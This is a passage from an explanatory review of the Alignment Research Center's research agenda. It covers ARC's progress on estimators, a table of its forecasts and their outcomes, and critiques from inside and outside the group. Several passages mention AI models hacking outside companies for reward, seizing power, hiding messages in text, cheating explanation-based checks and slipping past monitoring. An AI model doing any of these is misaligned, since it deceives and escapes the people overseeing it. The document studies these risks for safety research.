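ARC said it would consider matching sampling on this model "a major research breakthrough" and invited other researchers to try. The largest language models have billions of times as many parameters. ARC argued that researchers who hope to understand such models completely should first be able to explain a few hundred parameters easily. It regarded the work done by hand as a warm-up for automatic methods.

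### From random weights to trained ones

Hilton compared the overall plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so an estimator for random networks is the base case. The missing inductive step is a way to update the estimator each time gradient descent changes the weights.

Methods for random networks fail during training because they assume that each layer's activity is close to a bell curve and correct only for the simplest departures from it. Training can make a particular relation among many units important, but a layer of 256 units has about 370 billion groups of six, too many for an estimator to track. Hilton suspected that advice could specify which groups to track, and that a second algorithm could revise the advice at every training step. ARC has not published such an algorithm.

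One proposal is that the advice describe a new distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. Suppose training adds a pattern to a random 256 × 256 table of weights, and each entry in the pattern is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The pattern takes only 512 numbers to describe, although it changes all 65,536 weights. An estimator given the pattern could treat the remainder of each weight as random and use methods like the existing ones.

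The advice would thus compress only the structure. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer related this to sophistication, a concept from the theory of computation. A random string of digits has no short description that reproduces it exactly, but "it's random" captures everything important about it. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is typical. Winer hoped such advice could turn the problem of estimating a trained network, whose weights are far from random, into one of estimating a typical member of a more structured family.

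Hilton did not think the idea worked exactly as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to its own weights. The structure that matters might then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights might not reveal it.

The estimator must also handle inputs that don't follow a known formula. In one case Winer described, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. A mechanistic method can estimate the mean from examples and then calculate the network's average output. Its error shrinks at the same rate as the error from running the network on every example, but is smaller by a constant factor. Real requests to a language model are much harder to describe, and ARC had spent very little time on them.

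Hilton wrote that ARC was working on the extension to trained networks. The most recent research post on ARC's blog is Winer's overview from mid-2026, and ARC has not published the inductive step since then.

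## How has the group judged its own progress, and how have its forecasts fared?

ARC has met its recent targets for publishing work on random problems. It has missed, dropped or not yet reached most targets that required defining explanations or finding them in trained networks. The table lists the main goals and predictions that ARC and its researchers have stated since 2021 and the outcome of each as of early December 2026.

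| Goal or prediction | Stated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward solving ELK or understanding why it is hard | December 2021 | Partly met: the team found a new approach, but no solution and no clear reason why there isn't one |
| Find people to hire through the ELK contest | Early 2022 | Met: Hilton won a prize and later ran ARC |
| Find an estimator with all six desired properties | November 2022 | Dropped: ARC weakened the properties after a proof by Neyman, then adopted a different standard in 2025 |
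| Make significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking outputs against them | 2022 | Missed: ARC still had no definition in October 2024, and no precise statement of the checking task in mid-2026 |
| Solve either matrix completion problem | 2023 | Partly met: Angell solved weaker versions |
| Train explanations to minimize total surprise | June 2024 | Dropped |
| Estimate rare outputs of random networks, then update the estimates during training | September 2024 | Partly met: ARC can do this for wide random networks, but not yet during training |
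| Publish the results on half-spaces, random products and random networks | November 2025 | Met by the end of May 2026 |
| Estimate the average output of a wide network with one trained layer | November 2025 | Pending |
| Do the same for random recurrent networks | November 2025 | Pending |
| Estimate the accuracy of a 432-parameter model as efficiently as sampling does | January 2026 | Pending |
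| See the best algorithms for random networks avoid sampling | May 2026 | Pending, but variations of sampling did best in the contest's first phase |
| Open another hiring round for researchers within a few months | August 2026 | Pending |
| If the approach is failing, quite possibly find out within 6 to 12 months | August 2026 | Pending until 2027 |

Few of the early forecasts included a test that an outsider could apply. In December 2021, for example, Christiano gave a 25% chance that progress within a year would qualitatively change the picture. The team did change its approach in 2022, but nobody had said beforehand whether a new approach without a solution would count.

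The probabilities of overall success are also hard to compare. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a training strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%. By 2026 he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. The later figure counts only success before AI makes human researchers obsolete, so some of the drop may reflect faster AI progress rather than less confidence in the ideas.

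### The team's own assessments

In November 2025 Neyman wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that its conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He mostly credited the new goal of outperforming sampling. He also admitted that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark" for its progress, so his comparison with earlier years rests on his own impression, though he was well placed to form one. ARC's output is some evidence for his view. Within about six months of his post, ARC released the paper on random networks, the notes on random products and the AlgZoo models, and opened a public contest.

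Winer's assessment in mid-2026 was more mixed. He listed five ingredients that ARC's plan needs, and described very different amounts of progress on them:

- **Estimators that match sampling.** ARC still learned something important from each new type of network. Winer thought it could also hand out parts of this work, asking one academic to study transformers and another to study Turing machines.
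- **Finding structure and using it in an estimate.** Winer called much of the thinking here "half-baked". Good simple examples would be a huge win, and continued failure to understand even one nontrivial case "a huge red flag".
- **Real-world data.** Within a few months, this had gone from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of definite technical questions that it hadn't got around to.
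- **Something to align a model to.** ARC had spent very little time on this recently and would be unable to test its techniques for years.
- **Mechanistic anomaly detection.** This was optional and mostly on hold.

Winer was speaking for himself, not the whole Alignment Research Center, but his warning about structure is the most important item on the list, because better estimators for random networks cannot make up for a failure to find structure in trained ones. Three or four months later, Christiano gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down, which is hard to reconcile with Winer's remark about having to wait years.

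According to its website, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to keep working on theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about solving them or grows enough to branch out. It does not say what result would make it more pessimistic. ARC rejects any algorithm with a plausible story of failure, and it acknowledges that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

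For a long time, even ARC's own staff found the plan hard to judge. Matolcsi (2025) recalled in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that he volunteered to write public accounts of it shortly after joining in 2023, but kept putting this off because he could not describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it best. He never fully managed to, and he blamed his delay for much of ARC's silence about its agenda. When a full-time researcher cannot restate an agenda after more than a year, it is hard for outsiders to criticize and hard to pass on when people leave.

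An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 agreed that the plan was daunting and thought ARC's top priority should be finding and testing concrete points of disagreement. The sampling yardstick was a step toward this. Christiano joined the discussion in 2026 and considered ARC's bolder claims good news for "either succeeding or failing faster".

### Christiano's case for the gamble

Christiano, explaining why he was returning in August 2026, guessed a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. He used "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

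He sorted most current research into three kinds, and feared that they could all fail:

- Researchers try to shape how models generalize from their training. But very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details.
- They build monitoring and controls to stop harmful actions. But people may eventually be unable to recognize a harmful action even when someone points it out to them.
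- They look for signs of misalignment. But finding it helps little if nobody knows how to fix it.

In that case, Christiano expected this research to give people months or years, not decades, to find another approach. He expected that period to be chaotic, with little attention to spare for ambitious new projects, so he wanted to do much of the thinking beforehand. He also doubted that researchers would learn much by waiting to see how existing methods failed. In his view, a model that hacks a company to earn a reward might differ from one that tries to seize a government mainly in how capable it is.

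ARC is his preferred backup plan, and it rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He imagined simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table when a simple analysis predicts an even spread, and argued that people have eventually explained nearly all such cases. The second bet is that finding an explanation for what a neural network does is not much harder than training the network to do it.

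The history of mathematics supports the claim about difficulty only indirectly. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behavior, and Christiano hopes that a similar search can find explanations for it. ARC has not yet shown such a search working on a trained network.

He defined ARC's most ambitious goals as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, making this work for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He put the chance of achieving all three in time at about 10%.

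ARC can reach those goals only if both bets are right, and he gave less than even odds that explanations are this easy to find. An overall chance of 10% therefore implies that ARC has a better than one-in-five chance of succeeding in time if both bets are right. The figures are also consistent with a large chance that ARC is right about explanations but doesn't finish.

Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent". His example was a fall from 20% to 19.6%, which is 2% of the original risk, or 0.4 percentage points. Roughly, the calculation is

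relative reduction = chance of success × share of the risk that success removes × share of the credit due to ARC working now

If success would halve the risk and ARC's present work deserves 40% of the credit, the result is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%. The 50% and 40% figures are only illustrative, because Christiano said only that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's current work would make success significantly more likely. He also counted some smaller benefits, so full success may contribute less than 2%.

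The estimate assumes that ARC could succeed in the situations where people most need it. Takeover may be most likely if AI improves very quickly, but ARC would then also have the least time. If so, multiplying an average chance of success by an average risk overstates the benefit. Developers would also have to adopt the method and spend resources on explanations during training. One commenter pointed out that compact explanations of how AI systems accomplish difficult tasks could help people build capable systems more cheaply. Christiano's post does not mention reducing the estimate to account for that possibility.

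A 2% reduction is small, but ARC is a small group. Christiano argued that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some of these risky projects would succeed and the total risk would fall substantially. Fifty projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would together lower it from 20% to about 7%.

Most of these probabilities cannot be checked, but the prediction about failure is more useful because it has a date. Christiano thought that if ARC was going to fail, it had a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. He described several milestones in the comments but did not name a result that would settle the matter. ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

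He also suggested steps involving chess. ARC could start with games in which both sides choose random legal moves, and try to estimate White's chance of winning from a given position more accurately than by playing such games out. He thought this was probably very tractable. A much harder step would be to explain why the scores from NNUE, the neural network in the chess program Stockfish, correlate with who wins these random games. He guessed that this would be about half the work of explaining a language model.

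One participant in the White-Box contest replied that they had already explained AlgZoo. They posted a summary, written by the AI model Fable, of a tool that calculates the models' accuracy from their weights. For the 432-parameter model, the calculated accuracy of 0.953019 exactly matches the sampled accuracy. But sampling would need roughly 200 billion random lists to be reliable to six decimal places, so the calculation probably used the same lists as the sample. The summary also gives no running time for this model, so readers can't check whether it meets ARC's test, which is that the estimate takes no more work than sampling. The participant was keeping the code private, so the AlgZoo target remains open.

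### What outsiders made of the agenda

The most detailed outside appraisal is *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (Vaintrob, 2025). Dmitry Vaintrob came to AI safety from mathematics and is the commenter who compared ARC's map of its research to Stephen Wolfram's theory of physics. He spent about three months at ARC in spring 2024 and left unconvinced.

He thought ARC was trying to merge proof with statistical reasoning only because both appear in arguments such as the one for twin primes. Chemistry and information theory both help to explain DNA, but that doesn't mean a single theory combines them.

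Vaintrob changed his mind after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him. Suppose a circuit always outputs 0 because part of it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis and would output something else only if a case failed. Explaining the circuit requires knowing that the hypothesis is true. But if part of a circuit behaves like a random function with 100 output bits, the relevant fact is statistical, since the chance that all the bits are 0 is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A theory of why circuits behave in surprising ways has to handle both kinds of reason, so ARC's attempt to combine them made sense to him.

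He still expected any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to be false or impossible to prove, because a circuit's behavior may depend on a true statement that has no proof, or on a secret key. He therefore doubted that heuristic arguments would help much against models that conceal messages in ordinary text. ARC plans to deal with hidden reasons by watching the whole of training, but it does not yet have a working method.

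*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* ends with Vaintrob more optimistic about the agenda, though he did not find ARC's results exciting enough to show that the field was productive. He advised ARC to spend less time on universal questions about logic and cryptography, and more on particular systems and experiments. This advice also suits his own research, which borrows methods from statistical physics. ARC's later work on random networks is close to what he recommended, so his verdict on its results is partly out of date. His experience also confirms Matolcsi's point about communication, because he tried to understand ARC's ideas while working there and still missed a basic one.

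Arb Research spent about two hours on each topic for its 2025 review of technical AI safety. Its entry on heuristic explanations does not judge whether ARC will succeed in matching sampling. The reviewers expect success to produce human-readable methods with worst-case guarantees. However, ARC expects that people may be unable to read the explanations, and the sampling principle would guarantee accuracy only on average.

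The longest dispute in the comments on *Returning to ARC* was over Christiano's premise that existing methods have a 70–80% chance of holding up. One commenter thought no deployed method had any real chance of working on much more capable systems. The commenter argued that most alignment work consists of adding training tasks loosely associated with good behavior, and that developers supervise their models so poorly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking outside companies.

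Christiano answered that developers had not pushed existing methods to their limits and could reduce the risk a lot by doing so. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since a technical person might do more good by applying known methods well. If his critic is right that those methods will fail, the case for a backup plan is stronger than Christiano claimed, though ARC would be no more likely to provide one.

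Another commenter asked why a model would not learn to cheat the explanations, as it might learn to cheat ordinary tests. Christiano replied that a loss based on explanations, unlike an ordinary one, could depend on how a model would behave outside training, and that ARC would check any algorithm against a model that was trying to deceive it. ARC does not yet have an algorithm to check, so his reply describes what the method should do.

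A third commenter dismissed the agenda as a bet on P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly find any answer it can quickly check. The reply was that the agenda might well fail, but had little to do with P = NP. ARC claims only that it can quickly find short explanations for structure that training has already found, not every short explanation.

### Learning, or a retreat to easier problems?

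The best argument that ARC has been learning is that it usually changed direction after finding a specific fault. The breaker kept defeating penalties meant to favor an honest reporter. Neyman's proof ruled out a natural set of requirements for estimators, and Xu found flaws in activation modeling that better engineering would not fix. Anyone can now check ARC's estimates by comparing them with sampling, which was not possible when ARC had only lists of desirable properties.

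Some of ARC's claims have also become more ambitious. In 2025 it was willing to leave some facts about a chess program unexplained, but in 2026 it intended to explain everything that a purely computational system does. A group in retreat would more likely claim less. ARC also has a good reason to study random networks, because training starts from random weights and a method that fails on them has little chance of working later in training.

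On the other reading, ARC has kept moving to systems further from the ones it worries about. In 2021 it imagined an AI far more capable than people. In 2024 it tested its methods on language models with up to four layers, and since 2025 it has worked mostly on untrained networks. It has meanwhile postponed anomaly detection, real-world data and the question of what to align a model to. Finding explanations, which it named as the main risk in 2022, is still the main bottleneck. Making bolder claims about explaining everything carries little risk until someone tests them on a trained network.

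Adopting sampling as the benchmark seems to reflect learning, because trying to beat it led the team to refinements that it would otherwise have missed. But random networks are an easier problem, and solving them is progress on alignment only if the methods carry over to trained networks. The smallest step toward trained networks is to solve the wide network with one trained layer. Neyman reported substantial progress on this in November 2025, but a year later ARC had not published a solution. ARC has about five full-time researchers and several other projects to finish, so the delay is only weak evidence of failure. If ARC still has no method that works on a trained network by August 2027, when Christiano's 12 months run out, the case that it retreated will be much stronger.
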